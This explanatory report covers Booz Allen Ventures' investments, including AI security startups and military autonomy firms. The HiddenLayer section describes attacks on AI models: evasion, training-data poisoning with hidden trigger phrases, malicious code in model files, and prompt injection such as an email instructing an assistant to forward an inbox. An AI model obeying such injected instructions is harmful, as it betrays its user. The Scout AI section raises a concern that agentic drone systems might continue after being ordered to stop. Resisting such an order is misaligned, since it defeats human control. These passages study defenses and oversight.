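# Booz Allen Ventures' investments in AI security and defense technology startups

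## What is Booz Allen Ventures, and how does it invest?

Booz Allen Ventures is the corporate venture capital arm of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor based in McLean, Virginia. It buys small stakes in young technology companies whose products Booz Allen hopes to bring to federal agencies, especially the military and the intelligence services. By the end of April 2026, it had invested in 20 companies. Three of them, HiddenLayer, Credo AI and Reality Defender, sell products that protect AI systems, govern their use or detect their misuse. Most of the others supply software, drones, sensors or satellite technology with military uses.

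The parent company, Booz Allen, earned $11.2 billion in revenue in the year to March 31, 2026, nearly all of it under contracts with the US government, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). Its customers include all six branches of the military, the National Security Agency and civil agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounted for a tenth of that revenue. Booz Allen calls itself the federal government's largest AI provider, with about 400 active AI projects, and it also runs a large cybersecurity business.

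Corporate venture capital is investment by an established company in startups, both to help its own business and to earn a financial return. An ordinary venture capital firm invests other people's money and has to return it with a profit, which comes mostly when a startup lists on a stock exchange or is sold. A corporation can accept less profit if the startup's product helps its main business. A strategic investment is a stake bought mainly to gain access to a startup's technology or market, and is usually a minority share on undisclosed terms. Booz Allen also buys whole businesses. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) records that in June 2026 the company agreed to pay $720 million for the Mission Solutions business of Ultra I&C. That is more than twice the sum it has set aside for Booz Allen Ventures.

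Startups sell shares in rounds. The seed round comes first, then the larger Series A and Series B rounds. A bridge round funds a company between two of these. In most rounds, one investor leads by negotiating the price and terms, and the others invest on the same terms.

### From scouting unit to $300 million fund

Booz Allen Ventures grew out of a technology scouting unit that Booz Allen has run since 2015. By 2022 the unit had 25 to 30 people looking for startups whose products the government could use, according to FedScoop's *Booz Allen launches venture capital fund to invest in ‘disruptive technology’*. Brian MacCarthy, who had led the scouts for five years, wanted to invest in startups as well as advise them. Booz Allen first made what he described to Defense News as "trial deals". It invested in Latent AI, a machine learning company, in 2021. In the spring of 2022 it added Synthetaic,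 whose software labels objects in images, and Reveal Technology, which makes mapping software for the military.

On July 13, 2022, Booz Allen announced the formal launch of Booz Allen Ventures, with $100 million for early-stage companies in defense, AI and machine learning, cybersecurity, and "deep technology", which included quantum computing and 5G (Booz Allen, 2022). The fund sought dual-use technology, which is sold to civilian customers but also has military or intelligence uses. In Washington Technology's *Booz Allen formally stands up ventures arm*, MacCarthy said the firm put a dollar figure on the fund partly to show founders and other venture investors that it meant to stay.

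He planned four to six deals a year and, eventually, a portfolio of 20 to 30 companies. The arm kept to that pace, adding 14 companies after its launch, or just under five a year, for a total of 17 by July 2025. That month Booz Allen raised its commitment to $300 million, said it expected to make 20 to 25 new investments over the next five years, and added "reindustrialization", the revival of American manufacturing, to the fields it invests in. If the arm makes those investments and keeps its current stakes, it will hold stakes in 37 to 42 companies, well above the original target.

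MacCarthy had also hoped for an "evergreen" fund, which pays for new investments with the proceeds of old ones. Instead, the fund grew to $300 million because its parent company committed more money.

### How a deal runs

A deal starts with the scouts. Booz Allen's web page for the arm gives totals of more than 3,000 companies sourced, more than 1,000 met, 20 investments made and more than 40 teaming agreements signed. The page is undated, but it presents NODA AI, a deal of April 24, 2026, as one of the newest investments, so the totals date from then or later. By these figures, the arm has invested in at most one in 50 of the companies it met.

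At the launch, MacCarthy first considered whether a company's technology would help Booz Allen's own research and development. He also looked for products that would fill a gap for its government clients, and he wanted companies with at least some technology already in use outside the laboratory. He ruled out electric aircraft that take off vertically because they were years from the field and, in his words, "just too capital intensive". The arm invests in the United States and its Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but it didn't make its first foreign investment, in the British company Hadean, until March 2026.

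Booz Allen Ventures joins funding rounds led by venture capital firms or other strategic investors, but does not lead rounds itself. It aims to complete an investment in about 45 to 60 days. Following another investor probably helps it move this quickly, because the lead investor has already examined the company and settled the price. MacCarthy told FedScoop that having a well-established venture firm among the investors "takes a significant amount of risk off the diligence process", meaning the checks an investor makes before paying. But Booz Allen Ventures then depends on the lead investor's judgment and likely has less influence over the terms.

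Booz Allen Ventures invests alongside a range of co-investors. In Latent AI's Series A, it invested with the venture arm of Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer. Its fellow investors in Hadean's bridge round included Entrepreneurs First, Twin Track Ventures and the British Business Bank (Booz Allen, 2026).

MacCarthy said in 2022 that first checks would range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. A check of that size is a modest part of a large round, such as the $47 million that Firestorm Labs, a drone manufacturer, raised from all its investors in July 2025.

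After investing, Booz Allen helps startups sell to the government. Each startup gets an executive sponsor, a senior Booz Allen employee who gives advice and looks for openings. Booz Allen also points startups to work as subcontractors. In federal procurement, a prime contractor holds the contract with the agency and can pay other firms to do part of the job, so a startup that has never won a federal contract can reach an agency through a prime that has. Two companies can arrange this in advance through a teaming agreement, in which they agree to bid together, usually as prime contractor and subcontractor. Booz Allen was the prime contractor for 94% of its revenue in the year to March 2026, and subcontractors' services generated 26% of total revenue, or about $2.9 billion. However, startups compete with every other subcontractor for that work, and Booz Allen promises to make introductions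 and explore joint bids but doesn't guarantee business.

Booz Allen also advises the startups on federal security and regulatory requirements, does joint publicity with them and, in some cases, develops products with them. MacCarthy's idea was that the startups would focus on their products while Booz Allen handled government contracting. The startups spend the money itself on normal business needs. According to Virginia Business' *Booz Allen triples venture capital fund* (2025), Corsha, which verifies the identity of machines on a network, used it to hire ten people, and Shift5, which supplies data from military weapons and transportation systems, spent its share on research and development.

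### What a deal costs

Booz Allen does not disclose the size of its individual investments, but $100 million divided among 17 companies averages about $5.9 million each. *McLean-based Booz Allen triples its startup investments after spending $100M* (Clabaugh, 2025) reported that the arm had used almost, but not quite, all of the money, so this average is an upper limit. The average also includes any later investments in the same companies, which would make the initial investments smaller still. Over the three years after the launch, $100 million is about $33 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Booz Allen's annual revenue.

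Dividing the added $200 million by 20 to 25 new investments gives $8 million to $10 million per deal, but some of the money will probably go to follow-on investments, which are further purchases of shares in companies the arm already backs. Virginia Business reported a plan for five to seven investments a year, including follow-ons. Over five years, that would mean 25 to 35 deals averaging $5.7 million to $8 million, and the low end is close to the first fund's average. The tripling may therefore lead to larger stakes, or mostly to a greater number of them.

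Booz Allen's accounts give a rough check on how much the arm invests. The company's net payments for investments of all kinds were $24 million in the year to March 2024 and $23 million the year after. They rose to $232 million in the year to March 2026, but $178 million of that went into two outside venture funds. The other $54 million was still more than the two previous years combined. Spending varies from quarter to quarter. MarketBeat put the arm's investments at only $3 million for October to December 2025, when its company count did not grow. Booz Allen paid $88 million for strategic investments from April to June 2026, but its cash-flow statement does not separate stakes in startups from payments into funds.

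### The 20 holdings

When Booz Allen Ventures invested in Firestorm in July 2025, Booz Allen called it the arm's 17th investment and named the other 16 companies. Three more investments were announced in 2026: Hadean in March, and Ulysses and NODA AI in April. That brings the total to 20, which matches the number on the arm's web page. The July 2025 list has no dates, so for 11 companies the table shows only that the investment was made by that month.

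| Company | First investment | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Latent AI | 2021 | Machine learning software |
| RAIC Labs (formerly Synthetaic) | 2022 | Object labeling in images |
| Reveal Technology | 2022 | Mapping software for the military |
| Second Front | 2024 | Delivery of commercial software to government |
| Albedo | By July 2025 | Satellite imaging |
| ConductorAI | By July 2025 | AI for document review |
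| Corsha | By July 2025 | Machine identity |
| Credo AI | By July 2025 | AI governance |
| HiddenLayer | By July 2025 | Security of AI models |
| Hidden Level | By July 2025 | Drone detection |
| Quindar | By July 2025 | Satellite operations software |
| Reality Defender | By July 2025 | Deepfake detection |
| SEEQC | By July 2025 | Chips for quantum computing |
| Shift5 | By July 2025 | Data from weapons and vehicles |
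| Starfish Space | By July 2025 | Satellite servicing |
| Scout AI | 2025 | AI models for military robots |
| Firestorm Labs | 2025 | 3D-printed drones and mobile factories |
| Hadean | 2026 | Wargaming and simulation |
| Ulysses | 2026 | Surface and underwater vehicles |
| NODA AI | 2026 | Coordination of autonomous systems |

Booz Allen also holds two stakes that apparently don't belong to Booz Allen Ventures. In March 2025 it announced its "largest corporate venture capital investment to date", in Shield AI, whose software pilots aircraft and drones. Shield AI is missing from the list of 17 that Booz Allen published four months later. On April 30, 2026, Booz Allen disclosed a stake in the drone manufacturer PDW, which it described as in addition to Booz Allen Ventures' investments. Including these two, Booz Allen has announced direct stakes in 22 startups. If the Shield AI money came out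 of the first $100 million, the average for the other 17 falls below $5.9 million.

Exits, the sales of stakes that would show what the investments earned, are harder to track. The July 2025 list still included all three companies from the trial deals, so Booz Allen Ventures seems to have kept its oldest stakes for at least three years. The figure of 20 on the web page is the number of investments made, so it would still include companies whose shares the arm had sold.

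### The Andreessen Horowitz commitment

Booz Allen made its biggest venture commitment outside Booz Allen Ventures. On January 12, 2026, Booz Allen (2026) announced a partnership with the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which manages more than $90 billion. Booz Allen became a16z's first "Technology Acceleration Partner for Governments". It is to help growth-stage companies in a16z's portfolio (those past their early funding rounds) prepare their products for secure government networks, and to develop new products with them. The announcement gave no dollar amount, but later that month Horacio Rozanski, Booz Allen's chief executive, told investors that the company had committed $400 million to a16z's late-stage fund, as reported in GovExec's *Booz Allen commits $400M to Andreessen Horowitz's late-stage fund*.

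Booz Allen is a limited partner in that fund. A limited partner commits a fixed amount and pays it in portions when the fund's managers request money, which is known as a capital call. The managers choose the startups, the fund owns the shares, and the limited partner takes a share of the profits or losses across all the fund's investments. With a direct stake, Booz Allen picks the company, owns the shares itself and can gain or lose heavily on that one choice. Being a limited partner doesn't by itself create a working relationship with any particular startup, which is presumably why Booz Allen also signed the partnership.

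Booz Allen's annual report describes commitments of up to $400 million to one unnamed fund and up to $100 million to another, each with a ten-year term. The first amount matches Rozanski's figure. The filing does not link the second fund to Andreessen Horowitz, so $500 million would be the wrong total for the commitment to that firm.

On its web page, Booz Allen Ventures describes $400 million as "invested" in the a16z fund, which is also imprecise. By March 31, 2026, Booz Allen had paid a combined $178 million into the two funds and still owed $322 million, most of which it expects to pay in the funds' earlier years. Even if the full $178 million went to the a16z fund, more than half of the $400 million had not yet been paid.

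Booz Allen Ventures can also invest directly alongside Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In April 2026 it did so for the first time since the partnership began, joining the Series A of Ulysses, which makes underwater vehicles. a16z's $1.18 billion American Dynamism fund, which invests in defense and related industries, led the round. Booz Allen had committed its $400 million to a separate, late-stage a16z fund.

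## Which companies that secure or govern AI has it backed?

Booz Allen Ventures has three AI security startups in its portfolio. HiddenLayer protects AI models from attack. Credo AI sells software that organizations use to check their AI systems against laws and policies. Reality Defender detects deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI to pass as real.

If a government agency used AI to process benefit claims, HiddenLayer's software would look for malicious code in the agency's model and for hidden instructions in the documents that claimants upload. The agency could use Credo AI to record which rules apply to the system, who approved it and whether it passed a required test for bias. Reality Defender would help staff judge whether the face on a claimant's video call is genuine. These jobs overlap very little, because a model can meet every rule but be open to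 attack, or be well protected but treat claimants unfairly, and deepfakes usually come from AI systems that the agency doesn't run.

### The attacks HiddenLayer defends against

In 2022, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard founded HiddenLayer, which is based in Austin, Texas. According to CyberSecTools' product directory page *HiddenLayer*, the founders had experienced an attack on an AI model at the security company Cylance in 2019, when attackers studied the model's behavior and got malware past it. In this kind of attack, called model evasion, an attacker adjusts an input so that the model misjudges it.

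Booz Allen (2023) announced its investment on September 26, 2023, as a way to strengthen its work on adversarial AI, its term for attacks on machine learning models and defenses against them. Besides evasion, it listed three other problems. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. For example, someone who slips mislabeled photographs into a training set could teach a model to classify a tank as a truck. In data leakage, a model reveals private information, as when a chatbot repeats one patient's diagnosis to another. Malicious code injection hides a program in a model file, so an analyst who opens a downloaded model also starts software that steals passwords.

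That list did not include prompt injection, which is now central to HiddenLayer's business. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model obeys them against its user's wishes. An email could contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack is called an indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive through a document, web page or tool instead of the user's prompt.

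### From download to deployment

Organizations often download an open-source model instead of training their own, which saves time and money but means trusting a file from a stranger. HiddenLayer argues in a data sheet for its scanner that public model libraries often lack thorough security controls, so users take on the risk.

Much of this risk comes from a Python file format called pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding a model in memory. The computer runs them when someone loads the file, and they can include commands that have nothing to do with the model. Safer formats, which store only data, have not fully replaced it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI were among the publishers.

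Malicious models are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 recent uploads to three public platforms and found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One was built to give an attacker remote control of the user's computer and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it.

A retailer might download a language model from Hugging Face to answer customers' emails. HiddenLayer's first layer scans the model's files before anyone loads them. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* lists 11 categories of finding. Code that runs on loading ranks as critical. A model that contacts the internet on loading ranks as high, and so does one with a "graph payload", a secret behavior added to the sequence of calculations that the model performs. The scanner also flags certain functions as merely suspicious,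 because legitimate models use them too.

The scanner also produces a bill of materials, which lists the model's components. For two file formats, it adds a genealogy, which gives the retailer information about the model's ancestry, according to HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025).

None of the 11 categories covers behavior that a model learned from poisoned data. Such behavior is spread through the model's numerical weights, and the file may contain no malicious code. A genealogy might lead the retailer to a suspect ancestor, but it can't show that the ancestor's training data was clean. In February 2025, HiddenLayer listed scripts among the file types that its scanner recognized but did not scan, so customers had to check those separately.

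The second layer is simulated attack, or red teaming. The retailer sends the model hostile inputs and records which ones succeed. Because this tests the model's behavior, it can uncover faults that a file scan misses, such as a tendency to reveal private data. But it only covers the inputs tried. If poisoned training data causes the model to misbehave in response to one particular phrase, testers will miss the fault unless they happen to use that phrase.

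Once the model is answering real customers, a third layer monitors its inputs and outputs. HiddenLayer's *Detect and Stop AI Threats at Runtime* describes software that looks for prompt injection and exposed data, then blocks the action or redacts the text according to the deploying company's policy. This software should catch hidden instructions in a customer's email, and it could remove another customer's card number from a reply. It is less likely to catch a plausible but wrong answer about the returns policy, because such an answer doesn't look like an attack.

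HiddenLayer has marketed its monitoring as private, stating in a data sheet for its detection and response product that it observes only "vectorized inputs" (data already converted to numbers) and therefore needs no access to the customer's data. That claim seems unlikely to hold for its newer products for AI agents, which log prompts, commands and file reads.

### Agents and coding agents

Now suppose the retailer lets its model look up orders and issue refunds. The model has become part of an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, and a successful prompt injection could cost the retailer money instead of just producing a strange email. On March 23, HiddenLayer (2026) released new monitoring features for agents. Security staff can reconstruct a whole session, including the data and tools the agent used, search across sessions for unusual activity, and turn what they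 find into rules that block similar actions. Seeing the whole session helps because each step of an attack can look harmless. A retailer's agent normally reads emails, opens customer records and sends messages, but together these actions could amount to theft.

In August, HiddenLayer followed with Agent Harness Security, a product for coding agents, which read and change code and run commands on a programmer's computer. The harness is the software that connects an agent's language model to tools, files and memory. Purewal (2026) explains in *Agent Harness Security* that HiddenLayer secures the harness because an instruction hidden in source code may do no harm until the agent runs a command much later, and a conventional security tool would record the command but not what prompted it.

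The product connects to the coding agent through hooks, points where the agent's maker allows outside software to observe or intervene. HiddenLayer therefore depends on other companies, because its product can block or redact an action only if the coding agent supports that, as Purewal acknowledges. The same policy might stop a dangerous command in one agent but only record it in another. The product does report which of its rules it could enforce.

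### HiddenLayer's funding and growth

HiddenLayer raised a $50 million Series A in September 2023. Microsoft's venture fund M12 and Moore Strategic Ventures co-led the round, and Booz Allen Ventures, IBM Ventures, Capital One Ventures and Ten Eleven Ventures also invested, according to Shearman & Sterling (2023), the law firm that advised HiddenLayer on the deal. Booz Allen did not disclose the size of its stake or the exact date it invested, Demarest reported for C4ISRNET.

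On September 2, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million Series B led by Delta-v Capital. M12, Ten Eleven and Booz Allen Ventures, three of the six Series A investors, invested again, and Morgan Stanley joined. HiddenLayer has now raised about $156 million, including a $6 million seed round, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Booz Allen's second investment is a better sign of its confidence than the first, because it had already held a stake for three years. How much better depends on the amount it invested, but HiddenLayer's announcement did not give amounts for individual investors.

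HiddenLayer reports that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew more than tenfold in a year and that it signed more than 50 new platform customers, including banks, insurers, airlines and US defense and intelligence bodies. Sestito put the revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. If that means less than $100 million, the growth started from a low base of under $10 million. HiddenLayer also claims to help an unnamed developer of leading AI models secure "more than 700 million weekly users", but doesn't specify which part of the developer's service it protects.

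### Do such tools work?

No independent test of HiddenLayer's products appears to be public. HiddenLayer's *Secure the AI Harness Behind Autonomous Agents* advertises a reduction of more than 75% in "exposure to AI exploits" but gives no test method with the figure. Two testing firms are working on programs that could provide independent tests. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) describes a plan for testing AI security products, and NSS Labs (2026) is developing an evaluation of AI guardrails, the filters that control what goes into and comes out of a model.

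Researchers have tested comparable, mostly open-source tools. Ali and Case ran four model scanners on the 41 malicious models they had found. In *Beyond F1*, an eBay study, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same scanners on files they had built and sorted into 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups.

| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models caught | eBay test: groups with a verdict | eBay test: false alarms on harmless groups with a verdict |
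|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 93% | 135 of 135 | 60 of 65 |
| Fickling | 80% | 110 of 135 | 50 of 50 |
| PickleScan | 56% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelScan | 29% | 67 of 135 | 0 of 45 |

In these tests, the scanners that caught more also raised more false alarms. ModelScan's verdicts in the eBay test were all correct, but it reached one for only half of the groups. Ali and Case started from models that their own detection system had identified, so they could not count any that it missed. The eBay files were artificial, and some of the alarms counted as false were warnings about features that can run code, which a cautious security team might want to know about.

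False alarms are a serious problem when real attacks are so rare. Ali and Case's 41 cases came from 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about one in 2,600. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face itself uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. At that rate, 10,000 harmless pickle-based models would produce about 2,500 warnings. A clean result can also mislead. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that one scanner on Hugging Face returned "No issue" for a file format it didn't support, and recommended treating scanners as only a first line of defense.

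Results for runtime tools are even less consistent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors, none of them HiddenLayer's. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm per hundred harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another. The best detector on two benchmarks of agents' work caught 82% and 100% of the attacks, but only 38% in a third, made up of emails, tables and code. Another detector, at its normal setting, raised enough false alarms to interrupt 69% of the harmless tasks in one benchmark. Liu used fixed attacks from public collections, so detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

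HiddenLayer's commercial products may perform better or worse than these tools. But Liu's results suggest that a federal agency would learn little from even a good score on a public benchmark until it had tested the product on its own documents and tools.

### Credo AI

Booz Allen Ventures' stake in Credo AI is the oldest of the three. Booz Allen (2023) announced it on May 3, 2023.

Credo AI's software helps an organization track its AI systems and show that they comply with the rules. Its Policy Packs turn a law, standard or agency policy into requirements that staff can check. In the retailer's case, the compliance team would record the email model's purpose and who is responsible for it. A privacy rule might require proof that someone had tested the model for data leakage, and the engineers could submit the results of their simulated attacks. HiddenLayer's product can generate evidence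 for a governance system like Credo AI's, but it can't determine which rules apply or who has to sign off.

Booz Allen said it wanted to replace manual work. It argued that organizations mostly handled responsible AI through manual processes and best practices that "simply do not scale", while federal rules on AI were multiplying. It planned to build Credo AI's checks into the development, testing, deployment and monitoring of its clients' models, so that engineers and compliance staff would work from the same requirements. The announcement gave no figures for the time this would save or the violations it would prevent.

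The usefulness of governance software depends on the evidence people put into it. A record can look complete because a team ran a bias test and a manager accepted the result, even if the test was weak. The software also doesn't block attacks as they happen, though good records could help investigators afterward. Booz Allen still listed Credo AI among its holdings in July 2025, more than two years after the investment.

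### Reality Defender

Reality Defender, founded in 2021 and based in New York, examines media instead of models. A deepfake detector is an AI model trained on real and artificial examples to estimate whether a recording or image is genuine. Customers can build Reality Defender's detector into their own software to check video, audio, images and text. A bank, for instance, could screen callers' voices during calls and ask for further proof of identity if a voice seems artificial. As with HiddenLayer's scanner, the bank has to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, which in this case affect real customers. Detectors also have to keep up with new generators, whose output may lack the flaws that exposed older fakes.

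Booz Allen Ventures invested in the deepfake detection company Reality Defender as part of an expanded Series A totaling $33 million, which Reality Defender (2024) announced on October 22, 2024. Illuminate Financial led the expanded round, and the other investors included IBM Ventures and the consulting firm Accenture. Booz Allen announced its investment in November, according to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen's venture arm invests in deepfake prevention company* (2024). Matt Keating, Booz Allen's head of AI security, said clients needed tools to verify videos, images, audio recordings and phone calls. In the same announcement, Booz Allen described Credo AI as "responsible AI" and HiddenLayer as "secure AI", and presented deepfake detection as an addition to both.

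Reality Defender agreed in March 2026 to supply Orange Business, the corporate division of the French telecommunications company Orange, and also worked that year on a NATO experiment in cognitive warfare (attempts to influence how people think), according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender*. In August, the US accounting firm KPMG took a minority stake in the company and planned to integrate its technology.

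Accenture and Booz Allen both invested in Reality Defender in 2024, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists them among the startup's customers. Their business gives Reality Defender revenue and a way to reach their clients, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a company with no stake in the startup.

Reality Defender says that in December 2025 the research firm Gartner called it "currently the front-runner" in a market Gartner described as "nascent". Gartner cited the company's strategic capital, global distribution network and ability to analyze several types of media, none of which measures how accurate its detector is.

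## Which suppliers of defense AI has it backed?

Two of Booz Allen Ventures' holdings, Scout AI and NODA AI, make AI that directs drones and ground vehicles. Four others make software for analyzing images, drawing maps or rehearsing battles, and two more help new software reach government users. Most of the remaining defense companies make hardware such as drones, sensors and satellites.

### How Scout AI turns an order into movement

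Booz Allen Ventures has backed Scout AI, which Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in Sunnyvale, California, in August 2024. It joined the company's $15 million seed round, announced in April 2025, according to Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* (2025). It invested again in the company's $100 million Series A, which was led by Align Ventures and Draper Associates and announced on April 29, 2026 (Scout AI, 2026).

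The startup's main product is Fury, a vision-language-action model. Such a model turns video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction into commands the robot can carry out, as Flaherty explains in *Swarm control*.

Suppose a soldier tells a truck to follow a track and stop behind the barn. If the order is spoken, software first turns it into text. A typical model of this kind then processes the text and the latest camera images together as numbers, which lets it connect the word "barn" with the part of the image that shows one. It calculates the next movement, such as a steering angle and a speed, and the truck's control system carries it out. The model recalculates as the truck moves and the camera view changes, usually several times a second.

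The model learns to do this from examples that pair images and instructions with the right actions. Scout AI starts from existing language models, which have broad knowledge. Otis compared this to recruiting 18-year-olds and teaching them to be soldiers, in a TechCrunch article excerpted by OODA Loop.

Older autonomous vehicles mostly follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. One might stop at a fallen tree because nobody wrote a rule for it, whereas Fury is meant to find a way around. But engineers can't check a trained model's numerical weights the way they can read and check a rule, so they depend much more on testing.

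Scout AI (2025) says Fury uses only cameras. Cameras are cheap and, unlike radar and laser sensors, don't emit signals that an enemy could detect. But the model has to judge distances from images, which is probably harder in darkness or dust.

### Where a human decides

Fury can also direct several vehicles at once through the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that divides a mission among vehicles and coordinates them. A video that Scout AI (2026) released on February 18 shows it running a ground vehicle and several drones in central California.

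With such a system, a commander could type an order to find a red truck near a crossroads and destroy it. The orchestrator would write a plan, perhaps sending one drone along each road, and the commander would approve or reject it before anything moved. The orchestrator would then give each vehicle its task in a format that vehicle's software accepts. When a drone identified the truck, the orchestrator would redirect the other vehicles, order the attack and check the damage afterward.

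Scout AI says that a human commander approves the plan and then supervises. The company does not describe a second approval after a drone has found the target. The commander therefore approves the plan before knowing what the drone will find. If the drone picks out the wrong red truck, the commander has to notice the mistake and stop the attack in time.

Scout AI says the system keeps a human "in the loop for supervision". In debates about autonomous weapons, "in the loop" usually means a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" means a person watches and can intervene. The process Scout AI describes is closer to "on the loop". In April, the company said it had demonstrated a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission", apparently referring to the same event.

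Supervision also depends on a working radio link. Randy Yamada, a Booz Allen vice president, said Scout AI's technology would be important "specifically in communications-constrained environments", and Scout AI advertises that its orchestrator works with degraded communications. A supervisor is least able to call off an attack in those conditions. Scout AI does not explain in its announcement what a drone would do if it lost contact after the commander approved the plan.

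New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* raises the concern that systems built like office AI tools might invent plans "detached from reality" and carry on after their commander orders them to stop. Adcock says the orchestrator "keeps the human at the center". Scout AI has also brought in an outside firm, Edge Case Research, to check that Fury meets the Army's safety requirements, but that review is part of a contract for self-driving Army vehicles and may not cover how drones choose targets.

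### What the Army has tested

The Army contract is the best evidence of military interest in Fury. In August 2025, the Army made agreements worth about $15.5 million in total with Scout AI and two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). The three companies were to install their software on light infantry vehicles and deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. Textron Systems, an established military supplier, is fitting Fury to the vehicles.

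Scout AI gave a much larger figure when it announced the same award, saying the Army "may procure units up to $150 million in contract value" after a 16-month period, which ends around December 2026. The Army did not mention this sum in its announcement. The $150 million is a ceiling on possible purchases, and the Army first wants to find out whether commercial self-driving systems are reliable enough.

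Soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division tried out Scout AI's self-driving model at Fort Hood, Texas, on April 14, 2026, as Winston (2026) reported in *The First Team tests autonomous vehicles*. The Army described the exercise as experimentation to improve the model with the soldiers' feedback, and did not give results.

Scout AI reports $11 million in Department of War contracts in its first year, so the Army agreement, which covers driving, probably accounts for a large part of its early business. TechCrunch reported that Fury would be used first for logistics and "soon for autonomous weapons", so the armed version is still planned, though the company has demonstrated it.

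### NODA AI and its Pentagon role

Military veterans founded NODA AI in 2024. The company, based in Austin, Texas, and led by chief executive Philong Duong, makes only the software that coordinates the vehicles. Manufacturers often supply separate control systems for their own vehicles, so a unit with drones from three companies may need three systems. NODA AI wants operators to need only one. For example, if one manufacturer's boat detected an unknown ship, the software could send another manufacturer's drone to identify it.

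*NODA AI* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the startup raised a $25 million Series A in February 2026, led by Bessemer Venture Partners, with Booz Allen Ventures and Draper Associates among the other investors. Booz Allen announced its stake in April. Scout AI's orchestrator does much the same job, so Booz Allen Ventures and Draper Associates have each backed two potential competitors.

Booz Allen says the Pentagon chose NODA AI as the "sole orchestrator" for its Multi-domain Collaborative Autonomy program. No public government document appears to confirm this. The closest to official support is in Chowdhry's article, which quotes an unnamed senior official as saying NODA AI had been selected "to lead the development of the orchestration layer" for the program. This doesn't fully support the word "sole", because a company that leads development may still share the work with others.

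The claim may be accurate for that one program, but the Pentagon has not settled on a single orchestrator overall. In January 2026, it opened a competition for such software, with up to $100 million in awards, and expected to choose several winners, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had to complete each stage to reach the next. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed one of the organizing offices, said the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. That standard is demanding, but a person could understand an attack without having approved it.

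The Pentagon was still comparing products in April, when Jules Hurst, its acting comptroller, said staff were working with companies and "testing different systems and orchestration tools for autonomy". A commentary in Defense One (2026) also noted that Shield AI, another company in which Booz Allen holds a stake, had been selected to integrate its Hivemind software.

### The $55 billion plan

When Booz Allen announced the NODA AI investment, it said the Department of War had that week "announced a $55 billion plan to fund autonomous capabilities including orchestration", and that the plan matched NODA AI's technology. The figure comes from a budget request. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in fiscal year 2027. The group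 had received $225.9 million the year before.

Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98%, depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Breaking Defense called the prospects for future reconciliation bills "dim" because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in the November elections, and warned that the increase might last only one year.

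Most of the money would not be for software like NODA AI's. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including buying and maintaining vehicles and training people to use them. The request as reported gave no separate figure for orchestration, but the $100 million orchestrator competition equals about 0.2% of the total.

Since then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced plans for a permanent Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30, 2026, to combine the military's scattered drone programs. A November 30 memo set a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A full command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers without it. These plans make continued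 demand for autonomy software more likely, but they don't guarantee orders for any particular startup.

### Images, maps and wargames

The three trial investments before the fund's launch all went to companies that help troops interpret sensor data. One of them, Latent AI, compresses models to run on small devices. A common method is to store each of a model's weights less precisely. A model with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, but 100 megabytes at 8 bits. A drone could then recognize vehicles with its own small computer, without sending video to a distant data center. The rounding can make the model less accurate, so engineers have to test the compressed version again.

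RAIC Labs, formerly Synthetaic, addresses a shortage of training data. Analysts might label thousands of pictures of missile launchers to teach an ordinary model to find one in satellite images, but they may have only one or two pictures of a new weapon. Software like RAIC Labs' lets an analyst start with a few examples and search for similar-looking images. The analyst marks each result as right or wrong, and the software uses those answers to improve the next search.

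Reveal Technology makes mapping software. Programs of this kind can build a three-dimensional map from overlapping drone photographs by matching points, such as the corner of a roof, across the photographs and calculating each point's position. A patrol could use the map to see which streets are visible from that roof.

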